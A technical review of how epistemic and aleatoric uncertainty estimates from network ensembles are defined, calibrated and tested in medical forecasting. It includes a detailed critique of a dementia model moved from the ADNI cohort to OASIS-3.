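For epistemic uncertainty, the task was to tell original X-rays from copies with added noise, blur or masked areas. The AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.99, depending on the method. For aleatoric uncertainty, the task was to find the labels that the data set marks as uncertain. Almost every method scored between 0.58 and 0.62, only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance.

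Baur and colleagues then checked whether the epistemic estimate was better than the aleatoric estimate at detecting the altered images. Seed ensembles passed with both types of network, as did a less computationally demanding kind of ensemble whose members share most of their layers. Most of the other methods failed with at least one type. Baur and colleagues describe a strong correlation between the two estimates in the main text, but the correlations in the appendix vary more. On the altered images, most were between 0.1 and 0.5, and those for seed ensembles and dropout were negative with one of the two network types.

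The altered images are an imperfect test of separation. Blur and masks remove information from an X-ray, so a second radiologist could not recover the diagnosis either, and the aleatoric estimate should rise. de Jong and colleagues use a hidden object as their standard example of high aleatoric uncertainty. A method may therefore be working correctly if both its estimates rise on these images. The benchmark is better evidence of how a method handles damaged images than of how it handles patients from another hospital, whose X-rays may be clear.

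### When every member is wrong in the same way

All the ensemble methods have a blind spot that *Position* sets out through a standard decomposition. For a numerical outcome, the expected squared error of a forecast has three parts:

expected squared error = noise variance + (average fit − truth)² + variance of the fit

The middle part is the squared bias. An ensemble measures only the last part, and usually not all of it. The bias ends up in the aleatoric estimate, because the learned variance includes any error in the predicted mean. (The formula printed in the paper appears to count the noise twice. The learned variance should be the noise variance plus the squared bias.)

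Suppose that 300 patients fall into three equal groups by age at onset, and that decline is fastest in the youngest and oldest groups. Every bootstrap member is so heavily regularised that it can fit only a straight line. The best-fitting line is flat, predicting a decline of 3 points a year at every age of onset. The variance for each group is then learned from the prediction errors.

| Age at onset | True average change per year | Forecast | True noise variance | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
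|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 70 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.01 |
| 85 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.02 |

The forecast is worst for patients with onset at 70, but this group has the lowest epistemic estimate. The ensemble's estimates put almost all of the uncertainty down to the disease, although the variance is 5 and four fifths of it comes from the model.

This ensemble would pass most of the checks. With fewer patients, the fitted lines would vary more, so the epistemic estimate would rise while the aleatoric estimates stayed near 2, 5 and 2. Adding noise with a variance of 3 would raise every aleatoric estimate by 3. The two estimates are negatively correlated, which makes them look well separated. The total variance is also right, because the expected squared error for the middle group is about 5.

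A simulation with known noise would reveal the problem. The average error on held-out patients in each group would also reveal it, because averaging reduces the noise but not the bias. For 100 held-out patients aged 70 at onset, the outcomes would average 2 points below the forecast, with a standard error of only 0.1. Fitting a more flexible network would be another check, since the supposed aleatoric variance would fall from 5 to 1 without any new patients or measurements.

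Neural networks can fit curves, so the straight line exaggerates their bias, but the seed ensemble's errors on the oscillating curve show that they can be biased too. Jiménez and colleagues recommend testing for bias separately and treating the epistemic estimate as a lower bound on the reducible uncertainty. That advice seems right for clinical use, because regularisation usually distorts forecasts most for the rarest patients.

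### Disagreement over the concepts

Whether the extra variance of 4 in the middle group is aleatoric depends on the definition. A different paper also called *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) uses the same kind of example, a straight line fitted to curved data. Some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as whatever remains when the best model of the chosen type has unlimited data. Under that definition the 4 is aleatoric, because a straight line would not fit the curve even with more patients. Others count only the spread in the outcomes themselves, which excludes the 4.

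Kirchhof and colleagues list seven such schools of thought. Definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict just as sharply. Suppose that after training, only two plausible models remain, one giving a patient's risk of dementia as 0 and the other as 1. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement among plausible models, but close to its minimum if it is defined as the number of them. If it is defined as distance from the training data, it depends on how many similar patients that data includes.

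Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that two terms are too few for all the quantities researchers use them to describe. "Aleatoric" may refer to the spread of outcomes in the training cohort, the spread in the patients used for evaluation, the uncertainty that would remain after training on unlimited data, or the average variance predicted by the current networks. These can all differ. For example, ADNI volunteers may vary less than a memory clinic's patients, and the average variance from a few networks is only an estimate of what would remain with more data. Bickford Smith and colleagues interpret the correlations in the benchmarks as a sign that such estimates are inaccurate when data are limited.

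In a recent preprint, *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) disputes the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can remove. The argument rests on a constructed case, which can be put in clinical terms. A cohort includes only people whose symptoms began after 65. A hidden biological fact, equally likely to be true or false, determines whether all patients with early onset convert to dementia or none do, but it has no effect on patients in the cohort. The clinic needs a forecast for a patient whose symptoms began at 50.

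All the uncertainty in that forecast comes from not knowing the hidden fact, so the mutual information is at its maximum of 0.693. Another 10,000 older patients would not reduce it, but the outcome of one patient with early onset would remove it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only a different source of data can reduce. In a version of the example with some noise and a small proportion of young patients, extra recruitment reduces the uncertainty little until the cohort is large enough to contain about one young patient.

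Young also trained ensembles of eight small networks on the noisy version, where the true mutual information is 0.368. The ensembles' estimate of it fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because the networks had all learned the same sensible forecast of one half and stopped disagreeing. This experiment trains networks on many simulated versions of the problem, not on a single cohort. For a single data set, Young analyses a linear model with more weights than cases and finds that disagreement is proportional to the square of the scale of the random starting weights. Doubling that scale would quadruple the epistemic estimate even though the data stayed the same. Clinical networks are not linear, but the result is a good reason to check whether the estimate changes with training settings that should not matter.

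The definitions in the first section avoid Young's contradiction because uncertainty counts as aleatoric only if it would remain after training on any number of patients of the same kind. For the 50-year-old, those are other patients with early onset, and training on them would resolve the uncertainty. A high epistemic estimate still does not show which patients to recruit, and recruiting more from the same clinics may be useless.

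### A split for a stated decision

Kirchhof and colleagues, who write mainly about conversations with chatbots, criticise the two terms but accept that they remain useful elsewhere, provided that researchers state how they define each one and what they will use it for. Bickford Smith and colleagues would start with the decision to be made and the loss from each possible error. They define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action, which is the variance under squared error and the entropy under the logarithmic loss used in likelihood training. The reducible part is how much this uncertainty is expected to fall after collecting data in a specified way.

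A memory clinic might want more accurate dementia scores for a group with 25 training patients, a noise variance of 4 and an epistemic variance of 0.16. It can afford either to recruit 75 more such patients or to add a blood test that would explain a tenth of the noise. Recruiting the patients would reduce the epistemic variance to 0.04 and the expected squared error by 0.12. The test would reduce the error by about 0.4, so it is the better purchase. The clinic can make this comparison without settling the true nature of uncertainty, but it needs estimates of roughly the right size. If half of the supposed noise were bias, a better network might reduce the error more than either option.

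### Calibrating the estimates

Two proposals from 2026 use held-out outcomes to check or correct the estimates. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) extends ordinary calibration to ensembles that predict a yes-or-no outcome. Ordinary calibration requires that half of the patients with an average predicted risk of 50 per cent convert to dementia. The extension, epistemic calibration, requires this separately for each pattern of disagreement among the ensemble's members.

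Suppose that the five members predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for one group of patients, and all predict 0.5 for an equally large second group. If 70 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second convert, the overall rate is 50 per cent, which matches the mean prediction of 0.5, so the predictions pass an ordinary calibration check. Epistemic calibration fails in both groups. Hoarau shows that epistemic calibration is equivalent to requiring that the variance of the members' predictions equal their average squared distance from the group's true rate. In the first group the variance is 0.08, but the average squared distance is 0.08 + (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.12.

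The variance appears on both sides of the condition and cancels, so only the average prediction has to be right. If the ensemble members' predictions moved halfway towards their average, the epistemic estimate would fall to a quarter of its value and the ensemble would still pass. Five copies of one calibrated network would also pass, with an epistemic estimate of zero. Hoarau proves that in an epistemically calibrated model, disagreement carries no information about the outcome beyond the average prediction. The test can therefore show that disagreement marks patients whose predicted risks are systematically wrong, but not that the epistemic estimate is the right size.

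Joint uncertainty calibration (JUCAL), a method for ensembles of classifiers, adjusts the sizes directly. It fits two constants on held-out data, one that rescales the aleatoric part and one that rescales the disagreement, and chooses the pair that makes the observed outcomes most likely. The idea is easiest to see with variances, in a version for numerical outcomes:

calibrated variance = a × aleatoric estimate + b × epistemic estimate

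Suppose a common and a rare group both have an aleatoric estimate of 1, with epistemic estimates of 0.02 and 0.2. Their average squared errors on held-out patients are 1.1 and 2.0. Multiplying the aleatoric estimates by a = 1 and the epistemic estimates by b = 5 matches both errors exactly, which suggests that the ensemble understated its epistemic variance by a factor of five. A single constant applied to the total variance cannot match both. If the groups are equally large, the best single constant is about 1.37, which gives variances of 1.40 and 1.65, too large for the common group and too small for the rare one.

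The constants a and b are hard to determine when the two estimates are strongly correlated, because many combinations fit about equally well. The constants also cannot correct a wrong ranking. In the straight-line example, the group with the worst forecast has the lowest epistemic estimate, and multiplying all three estimates by the same constant does not change that.

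## Checking whether epistemic estimates track error on rare cases

A clinical team has to check whether high epistemic estimates go to the patients with the least accurate forecasts, because rescaling cannot correct a wrong ranking. This check matters most for rare groups, where models tend to make more errors. In *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition on chest X-rays, every team did substantially worse on rare findings than on findings present in more than 10 per cent of images. Hariharan and colleagues report higher epistemic estimates for rare courses of Alzheimer's disease, but not whether the forecasts for those patients were less accurate.

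### Measures of error tracking

The rank correlation between the estimate and the size of the error shows whether larger estimates generally come with larger errors. Even perfect estimates can have a low rank correlation. Suppose forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1 for half the patients and 2 for the rest, and each patient's estimate is exactly right. The rank correlation is only about 0.36, because many patients with the larger standard deviation still end up near the predicted value.

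If each forecast is either right or wrong, the AUROC for detecting errors is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong forecast has a higher epistemic estimate than a randomly chosen right one. For a dementia score, the team first has to choose what counts as wrong, for example an error of more than 2 points.

A referral curve is the check closest to clinical use. The team refers the patients with the highest estimates to a clinician, calculates the error rate among the rest, and repeats this for larger shares of patients. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) calls the share of patients not referred "coverage" and their error rate "risk". The curve shows the error rate that remains at a given referral workload, but it also depends on the model's overall accuracy. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) points out that an ensemble may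 have a lower curve than a single network simply because it makes fewer errors, and therefore prefers the AUROC for comparing methods.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which heavily weights errors on the most confident forecasts. If the only error among 100 patients is on the most confident forecast, the risk is 100 per cent when the model keeps one patient, 50 per cent when it keeps two, and so on, for an average of 5.2 per cent. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes a version that counts errors among the kept patients as a share of all patients, so the same error gives an average of 1 per cent.

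### Total uncertainty as the baseline

Noise in the outcome also causes errors, so even a perfect epistemic estimate may predict errors poorly. The woman of 74 and the man of 52 in the first section have epistemic estimates of 0.1 and 4.0, but the same total variance of 5.0 and so the same expected squared error. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) uses total uncertainty for referral for this reason. The total is the natural baseline for an epistemic estimate. Another check is to compare patients with similar aleatoric estimates and see whether those with higher epistemic estimates have larger errors.

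In *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation*, Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues (2025) trained 500 networks with different starting weights to predict whether men with prostate cancer would die of it within 13 years, as 536 of the 7,664 men did. They ranked the men by total uncertainty and separately by the epistemic estimate, then calculated the average loss in overlapping groups, each a third of the cohort. The loss rose almost perfectly in step with total uncertainty, but fell as the epistemic estimate rose. Groups this large smooth out chance variation, so the near-perfect result for total uncertainty applies to averages and not to individual men.

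With 500 networks, the cause was not a small ensemble. Blattmann and colleagues measured disagreement as the variance of the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted risk. If p comes from n similar patients, this variance is approximately

1 / (n p(1 − p))

With 100 similar patients, the variance of the estimated log-odds is 0.04 for a risk of 50 per cent and 0.51 for a risk of 2 per cent. The 2 per cent risk is less certain in relative terms, since the true figure could easily be 1 or 4 per cent. But a forecast that a man at 2 per cent risk will not die of prostate cancer is nearly always right, so some of the predictions least likely to be wrong have the highest estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

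Blattmann and colleagues consider this a fault in the ensemble. In simulated data where noise and the density of training cases varied independently, the ensemble's epistemic estimate followed the noise more closely than the density. They had better results with a network whose last layer is a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training cases. This network's epistemic estimate rose with the loss on the real patients, and its AUROC for predicting deaths was also about 0.86. This alternative is promising, but the study's clinical evidence comes from one cohort.

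### Higher estimates in some ADNI groups

Hariharan and colleagues break down their uncertainty estimates for the dementia score in two ways.

| Group | Epistemic fraction | Epistemic standard deviation | Aleatoric standard deviation | Test records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 5.5% | 0.092 | 0.644 | not reported |
| Slow decline | 3.3% | 0.059 | 0.670 | not reported |
| Moderate decline | 10.3% | 0.399 | 1.268 | not reported |
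| Rapid progression | 10.7% | 0.415 | 1.348 | not reported |
| Cognitively normal | 7.1% | 0.123 | 0.583 | 333 |
| MCI | 26.7% | 0.600 | 0.901 | 420 |
| Dementia | 35.5% | 0.959 | 1.285 | 121 |

They conclude that the model "correctly signals" greater uncertainty about underrepresented patients. Supporting this would require showing that errors are larger in the groups with higher uncertainty estimates, but they don't report forecast errors by group on ADNI.

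The closest figures are the calibration errors for predicted diagnoses, which run in the opposite direction: 0.095 for normal patients, 0.040 for MCI and 0.034 for dementia. The model underestimated how many normal patients would stay normal. Hariharan and colleagues think this is because they deliberately oversampled patients whose diagnosis changed during training. Every member would have learned that bias, so it would not show up as disagreement. A group with a low epistemic fraction can therefore have badly calibrated forecasts, although these errors concern diagnoses and not dementia scores, so they do not show that the epistemic estimate fails.

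The researchers formed the first four groups by clustering the model's simulated trajectories, not observed courses of illness, so "rapid progression" means that the model forecast a rapid decline. A patient who declined rapidly after the model forecast stability would count as stable, even though a clinic would most want to detect this kind of failure.

It is also unclear whether rarity explains the pattern. Hariharan and colleagues do not give the sizes of the first four groups. MCI has the most test records of any diagnosis, and it was probably common in training too, because the split preserved the proportions of baseline diagnoses. Yet its epistemic fraction is nearly four times that of the normal group.

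### Fractions that do not add up

The epistemic fractions for the three diagnoses average 20.5 per cent when weighted by the number of records. The overall figure for the same score is 10.3 per cent.

Missing records are an unlikely explanation. To bring the average down to 10.3 per cent, the overall calculation would need about 860 additional records with no epistemic uncertainty, almost as many as the 874 in the table. Pooling the variances before dividing gives about 29 per cent, which widens the gap. The standard deviations do not match either. The epistemic ones average 0.468 across the diagnoses, compared with 0.275 overall, while the aleatoric ones average 0.833, compared with 0.913. Averaging variances in one table and standard deviations in the other would not explain this, because it would shift both figures in the same direction.

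The groups based on simulated courses add another contradiction. None has a fraction above 10.7 per cent, so together they cannot average 20.5 per cent. Even an average of 10.3 per cent would require at least 92 per cent of the records to be in the moderate and rapid groups, which the preprint describes as underrepresented.

The tables therefore probably come from different calculations, which may use different forecast visits, trained ensembles or sets of records. The preprint's abstract links to the code, which may show how they differ. For now, the sizes of the fractions are unreliable.

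The ordering of the diagnoses may be more robust, since Hariharan and colleagues report that it held for all four ways of training the ensemble. But their printed subtraction formula counts noise from earlier visits as epistemic, so it could produce the same ordering even if all the members agreed. Suppose each score equals r times the previous score plus fresh noise of constant variance. At the second visit, five identical networks would have an apparent epistemic fraction of r² / (1 + r²). Values of r chosen to match the table (0.28, 0.60 and 0.74) give about 7, 26 and 35 per cent. The formula would therefore give higher fractions to patients whose early changes persist and widen their range of possible futures, whether or not epistemic uncertainty was higher for them.

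### How rare cases escape

A bootstrap ensemble can detect a rare group only if the group's patients are in the training data and affect the forecasts. Suppose the average yearly change in dementia score is 4 in a rare group and 1 in all other patients. Regularisation pulls the forecast for the rare group towards 1, as if 20 ordinary patients had been added to it. If we ignore noise in the outcomes, resampling gives the following results.

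| Rare patients in training | Average forecast | Error | Standard deviation between members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 |

As the number of rare patients rises from 4 to 100, the disagreement and the error both fall, as they should. As the number drops below 4, the disagreement falls while the error grows. With no rare patients in the cohort, resampling causes no disagreement about them, because no resample can include them. Different starting weights may still cause some disagreement, but it isn't guaranteed to be large enough.

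Ensemble members may also share a shortcut. If most patients with a normal hippocampus decline slowly, every network will probably learn that rule, and all of them will be wrong about a patient whose disease affects other parts of the brain first. Members that start training from the same weights are especially likely to share these errors. *Quantifying the reliability gap in cross-domain plant disease classification* tested such an ensemble on leaf photographs. Its members disagreed slightly less about diseases absent from training (average mutual information 0.0184) than about familiar ones (0.0205). The AUROC of its epistemic score was 0.397, worse than chance. The members of a second ensemble, built on fixed features from a pretrained network, disagreed about twice as much on the unfamiliar diseases.

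Finally, a patient with a rare disease can look like a patient with a common one. The extra error is aleatoric if no measurement distinguishes the two diseases. If the measurements do contain the difference, the network may have had too few examples to learn that it matters. *Responsible model deployment via model-agnostic uncertainty learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2022) gives an example from photographs of clothing, in which a network labelled an unusual shirt with 0.94 confidence although its training data contained hardly any shirts like it.

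### The diabetic retinopathy benchmark

Band and colleagues tested twelve methods on photographs of the retina, where damage from diabetes can threaten sight. The networks had to distinguish moderate or worse damage from mild or none. All the referral decisions used total uncertainty, so the results show how well referral works but do not test the epistemic estimate alone.

In the first experiment, the researchers removed all severe cases from the training data, leaving 33,545 photographs, and tested the networks on 3,524 severe ones. Accuracy rose steadily as the networks referred more cases. Monte Carlo dropout, which includes both kinds of uncertainty, classified every remaining case correctly after referring about half. A single network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more to do so. However, several methods, including the single network, assigned low uncertainty to many of their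 errors. Every patient in this test had the disease, so these errors were missed cases that referral would not catch.

Severe disease is a relatively easy kind of rare case because it often has the same signs as moderate disease, only stronger. The networks' AUROC for detecting disease improved when the researchers added severe cases to the test set. A rare form with different signs would be a harder test.

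In the second experiment, the networks trained on photographs from the United States and then classified 2,929 photographs from India, taken with different equipment. The table shows the results for a seed ensemble of three networks.

| Test photographs | Share referred | AUROC for disease among the rest | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 0.903 | 9.7% |
| United States | 50% | 0.917 | 2.8% |
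| United States | 70% | 0.950 | 2.1% |
| India | None | 0.942 | 12.5% |
| India | 50% | 0.912 | 7.6% |
| India | 70% | 0.674 | 9.9% |

Without referral, the ensemble's AUROC was higher in India than in the United States, so a hospital checking only this figure would have expected the model to transfer well. With 70 per cent of cases referred, the AUROC was below 0.78 for nine of the twelve methods. Band and colleagues describe referral by uncertainty as no better than random, but the seed ensemble did better than random referral, which would have left its error rate at about 12.5 per cent.

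Still, the error rate rose from 7.6 to 9.9 per cent when the ensemble referred 70 per cent of photographs instead of 50. It was wrong on about 10 per cent of the 30 per cent it was most confident about, but on about 4 per cent of the next 20 per cent. A clinic that automated only the most confident predictions would have kept some of the least accurate predictions.

### Recent results by group

Few studies report both errors and uncertainty for each group. *Med-AR* (Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training networks on chest X-rays and describes uncertainty evaluation for rare findings as relatively underexplored. It reports detection performance separately for common and rare findings, but referral performance by dataset. The best networks improved on both measures on the public datasets, but the common findings could account for the improvement in referral, so the results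 do not show whether uncertainty identified the errors on rare findings.

*Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification* (2025) reports its uncertainty results separately for common, intermediate and rare classes. The total entropy from its Bayesian method performed better than two other scores in all three groups. This supports choosing total entropy over those two scores, but results for total entropy cannot show whether an epistemic estimate adds anything.

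*Spatially identifying regions of tumor recurrence in patients with suspected recurrent glioma* (Ellison, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested an ensemble's epistemic estimate separately for each class. The ensemble was trained on MRI measurements around 254 tissue samples to distinguish recurrent tumour from other abnormal tissue, much of it damaged by treatment. For recurrent tumour, higher epistemic uncertainty went with more errors (p = 0.004). For the other tissue, it went with fewer errors, though this could be chance (p = 0.067). A referral rule tested only on recurrent tumour might therefore fail on the other tissue, and pooling the results could hide this.

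Referral can also widen the accuracy gap between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found on five image and text datasets that withholding uncertain predictions can improve average accuracy while lowering accuracy for some groups. Suppose a model makes 90 errors on 900 common patients and 40 on 100 rare ones. It then refers 195 common patients, 60 of whom had wrong predictions, and five rare patients, all of whom had correct ones. The overall error rate among the remaining patients falls from 13 to 8.8 per cent, but the rate for rare patients rises from 40 to 42 per cent.

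### A procedure for rare groups

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends reporting calibration and sensitivity to rare classes separately from overall performance. A team could check an epistemic estimate as follows.

1. **Define the groups before looking at the forecasts.** Use facts known at the time of the forecast, such as age at onset or diagnosis, and also examine patients by their observed course. Groups based on the model's own forecasts hide its misses.
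2. **Calculate the error in each group.** Report the average squared error and the average signed error, which can reveal a bias shared by all the members. With normally distributed errors, the relative standard error of the average squared error is √(2/n), or 20 per cent for 50 patients.
3. **Measure error detection within each group.** Calculate the AUROC for the epistemic estimate and for total uncertainty. A pooled figure can mislead. If 5 per cent of forecasts are wrong in a group of 900 and 40 per cent in a group of 100, an estimate that is simply higher for everyone in the second group has a pooled AUROC of 0.70. Within either group it is no better than chance.
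4. **Resample whole patients to get intervals.** The 874 ADNI test records, for example, come from only about 306 participants.
5. **Set a minimum group size.** With 40 wrong and 160 right forecasts from different patients, the 95 per cent interval for an AUROC near 0.5 is about ±0.10. With 10 wrong and 40 right, it is ±0.20, too wide to distinguish a useful estimate from a useless one. A reasonable minimum is 40 errors, or 200 patients if one forecast in five is wrong. The team should report smaller groups as untested, and a service could refer all such patients whatever their epistemic estimates.

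## Testing the estimate on an external cohort: ADNI to OASIS-3

Even a rare group within ADNI was assessed with ADNI's own scanners, tests and diagnostic rules. Patients from another study may differ in all of these at once, so a test on them takes more preparation:

1. Freeze the model, including the constants that scale its inputs and any referral threshold, before anyone looks at the new outcomes.
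2. Harmonise the measurements, so that each input means the same thing in both cohorts.
3. Describe how the patients and their measurements differ.
4. Measure how much accuracy the model loses.
5. Compare the aleatoric and epistemic estimates between the cohorts, with confidence intervals.
6. Repeat the comparison within each diagnosis.
7. Check whether the patients with higher epistemic estimates in the new cohort have larger errors.

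Hariharan and colleagues did much of this on OASIS-3, a collection of scans and assessments from 30 years of research at Washington University. They drew 300 patients at random and applied the ADNI model to them without retraining it. But they gave no intervals for the change in either estimate and did not repeat the comparison by diagnosis.

### Measurements that share a name

The team matched most inputs directly, including the dementia ratings, the MRI measurements and the diagnosis, but the matched values may not be comparable. The data dictionary from OASIS (2022) lists eight MRI scanners of two field strengths, and the image-processing software also varied with field strength. When OASIS researchers scanned 69 people on two different machines within two weeks, the two sets of left hippocampal volumes had a concordance of 0.83, where 1 means identical values. (Two possible outliers lowered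 this figure, and the concordance of the ranks was 0.92.) According to ADNI's *Tabular MR data* page, several laboratories produced its MRI measurements, and their procedures may have changed over time.

Hariharan and colleagues do not describe a check for such differences. One check would be to compare hippocampal volumes between the two cohorts in healthy people of the same age and sex, where they should be similar. The check matters because the epistemic estimate rose most for hippocampal volume, and a change of scanner or software could have caused some of that rise.

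The cohorts' diagnoses may not match either. *Quantifying generalization error in machine learning prediction of cognitive decline* (Hüppi, Langer and Vieira, 2026) reports the diagnoses at each participant's first matched visit. In ADNI, 607 of 1,237 people had MCI, compared with only 12 of 632 in OASIS-3, although many more in OASIS-3 had ratings in the mildly impaired range at some point. Clinicians at Washington University evidently gave the MCI label much less often. Hariharan and colleagues do not explain whether they used these diagnoses or derived their own from the ratings.

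### Filling in the missing cognitive tests

OASIS-3 lacks six cognitive test scores that the model uses. Four are scores for parts of the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a short cognitive test. ADNI has these scores separately, but OASIS-3 has only the total. The other two are from the ADAS-Cog, a longer test that OASIS-3 participants did not take. Hariharan and colleagues filled in all six values with the ADNI training averages. The model has no other cognitive test inputs apart from the clinicians' ratings, so it received the same test scores for every OASIS-3 patient.

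Using constant average values adds error because they make a healthy person look worse than he is and a person with dementia look better. Hariharan and colleagues acknowledge that this limits accuracy, but they argue that it also makes their epistemic result conservative, since constant values hide differences between the cohorts. That is true of each input alone, but an average value can be unusual in combination with the patient's other values.

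Suppose a linear model has two measures of impairment as inputs, x₁ and x₂, each scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.8 in the training data. The model's epistemic variance grows with the patient's squared distance from the training data, which is

d² = (x₁² − 1.6x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.36

Replacing the second measure with its average of 0 has the following effect.

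| Patient | True values | d² with true values | d² after filling in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on both measures | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impaired on both | 2, 2 | 4.4 | 11.1 |
| Impaired on the first only | 2, −1 | 22.8 | 11.1 |

Filling in the average makes the second patient, who is ordinary, look unusual, and makes the third, who is unusual, look less so. In a new cohort exactly like the training patients, it would raise the mean d² from 2 to 2.8, and the epistemic estimate would rise even though the patients were no different. If the absolute correlation were below about 0.71, both would fall instead. Hüppi and colleagues report a correlation of −0.72 between the dementia score and the MMSE total in ADNI, which is close to that threshold in size. A neural network with six filled-in inputs is more complicated, but the example shows that the epistemic result need not be conservative.

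The orientation score is a further problem because it is one of the three quantities the model forecasts. Each OASIS-3 forecast of orientation starts from the ADNI average and cannot be checked, because OASIS-3 has no orientation scores.

As a control, the team could fill in the same six averages for the ADNI test patients and run the model again. Any change in accuracy or in the epistemic estimate would then come from the missing tests, not the new cohort. A cleaner solution is to train a second model without those inputs. Hüppi and colleagues took this approach, dropping any input with more than 25 per cent of its values missing in either cohort, which reduced their non-MRI inputs from 66 to 48.

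### How the patients differ

Hariharan and colleagues compared the cohorts on each input separately using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest difference between the proportions of the two cohorts that fall below any given value. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. It was 0.412 for hippocampal volume, which they name as the most shifted input, 0.384 for the dementia score, 0.091 for education and 0.074 for sex. However, the statistic is at least 0.5 when everyone in one cohort has the same value, unless many people in the other cohort also have exactly that value. The largest shifts in the inputs the model received were therefore probably in the six filled-in scores.

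The statistic also measures the size of a difference but not its direction. Hariharan and colleagues describe the OASIS-3 patients as older than ADNI's and more likely to have established dementia. The figures from Hüppi and colleagues only partly match this description. Dementia was slightly more common in their OASIS-3 sample than in their ADNI sample (18 per cent against 14), but the average age was about 71 in both, and the average dementia score was lower in OASIS-3 (0.62 against 1.38). Their OASIS-3 sample also included several types of dementia, whereas the only type in their ADNI sample was Alzheimer's disease.

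The description should also include outcomes. In the liver-surgery cohorts of Bertsimas and colleagues, the difference in average outcome between two cohorts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with calibration error for patients who had surgery alone, and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. A team can calculate that difference from published survival figures. For dementia, the equivalent is the rate of decline. Hüppi and colleagues found that the dementia score rose by 0.46 points a year in ADNI and 0.25 in OASIS-3.

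### The loss of accuracy

The model predicted the next diagnosis less accurately by every measure except errors of two stages, which were absent or nearly absent in both cohorts.

| Measure | ADNI | OASIS-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.897 | 0.731 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.883 | 0.749 |
| AUROC, averaged over diagnoses | 0.969 | 0.881 |
| AUROC, MCI against dementia | 0.961 | 0.803 |

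Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement between predicted and actual diagnoses. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and an error of two stages counts four times as much as an error of one. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct predictions within each diagnosis, averaged over the three diagnoses. Its fall means the average error rate roughly doubled, from 12 to 25 per cent. A change in the proportions of the three diagnoses would not by itself cause this increase.

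A difference in how clinicians use the labels could lower performance on OASIS-3. If the team used the OASIS-3 diagnoses and the 300 patients resembled Hüppi and colleagues' sample, only about six had MCI at the start. A third of the balanced accuracy would then depend on those few people, as would the AUROC for MCI against dementia, which had one of the largest falls in the study.

The result should also be compared with a simple baseline that repeats the patient's latest diagnosis, which the model receives as input. Hariharan and colleagues do not report how well this baseline does. It might have beaten the model, because most people keep the same diagnosis from one visit to the next. In the full OASIS-3 cohort, at least 838 of 1,377 participants had the same overall dementia rating at every recorded visit.

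They also report no errors for the forecast dementia scores or hippocampal volumes in OASIS-3, although their uncertainty ratios are for those forecasts. The errors could have risen or fallen between the cohorts. Hüppi and colleagues trained a different type of model, a random forest, to predict each person's yearly change in dementia score. From ADNI to OASIS-3, the share of the variation it explained fell from 41 to 31 per cent, but its average squared error also fell, from 0.55 to 0.26, because people in OASIS-3 changed less and were easier to predict.

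Comparing the ADNI-trained model with one trained on OASIS-3, which had an average squared error of 0.21, gives a better measure of what the first model had failed to learn. Training on ADNI instead of OASIS-3 added about 0.05 to the error. For models that used only MRI measurements, it added 0.10 (0.38 against 0.28), and the ADNI-trained version predicted slightly worse than giving everyone the average change in OASIS-3. An epistemic estimate should track this extra error, which can grow even while the total error shrinks.

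### The change in the two estimates

Hariharan and colleagues expected the epistemic estimate to be higher on OASIS-3 than on ADNI and the aleatoric estimate to be about the same. The ratios of the OASIS-3 estimates to the ADNI estimates were consistent with this.

| Forecast | Epistemic ratio | Aleatoric ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia score | 1.34 | 1.06 |
| Orientation score | 1.21 | 0.98 |
| Hippocampal volume | 1.47 | 1.09 |

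They also report that the epistemic estimate was higher at every forecast step. But they give no intervals for the ratios, which are subject to two sources of chance. The first is which patients were included. In ADNI, the epistemic standard deviation for the dementia score has a mean of 0.47, and differences between diagnoses alone give it a spread of 0.30. With about 300 patients in each cohort, that spread would give the ratio of 1.34 a 95 per cent interval of about 1.2 to 1.5, and variation among patients with the same diagnosis would widen it. This variation probably does not explain the whole rise, but it could explain much of the difference between 1.21 and 1.47.

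The other source is the choice of five networks, whose effect is harder to assess. If each network deviated from the others by the same amount for every patient in a cohort, and its deviations in the two cohorts were unrelated, chance alone could produce any ratio between about 0.3 and 3.1. The true uncertainty is probably much smaller than in this extreme case, because the deviations vary from patient to patient and the same networks make the forecasts for both cohorts. Measuring it would require training the whole ensemble several times.

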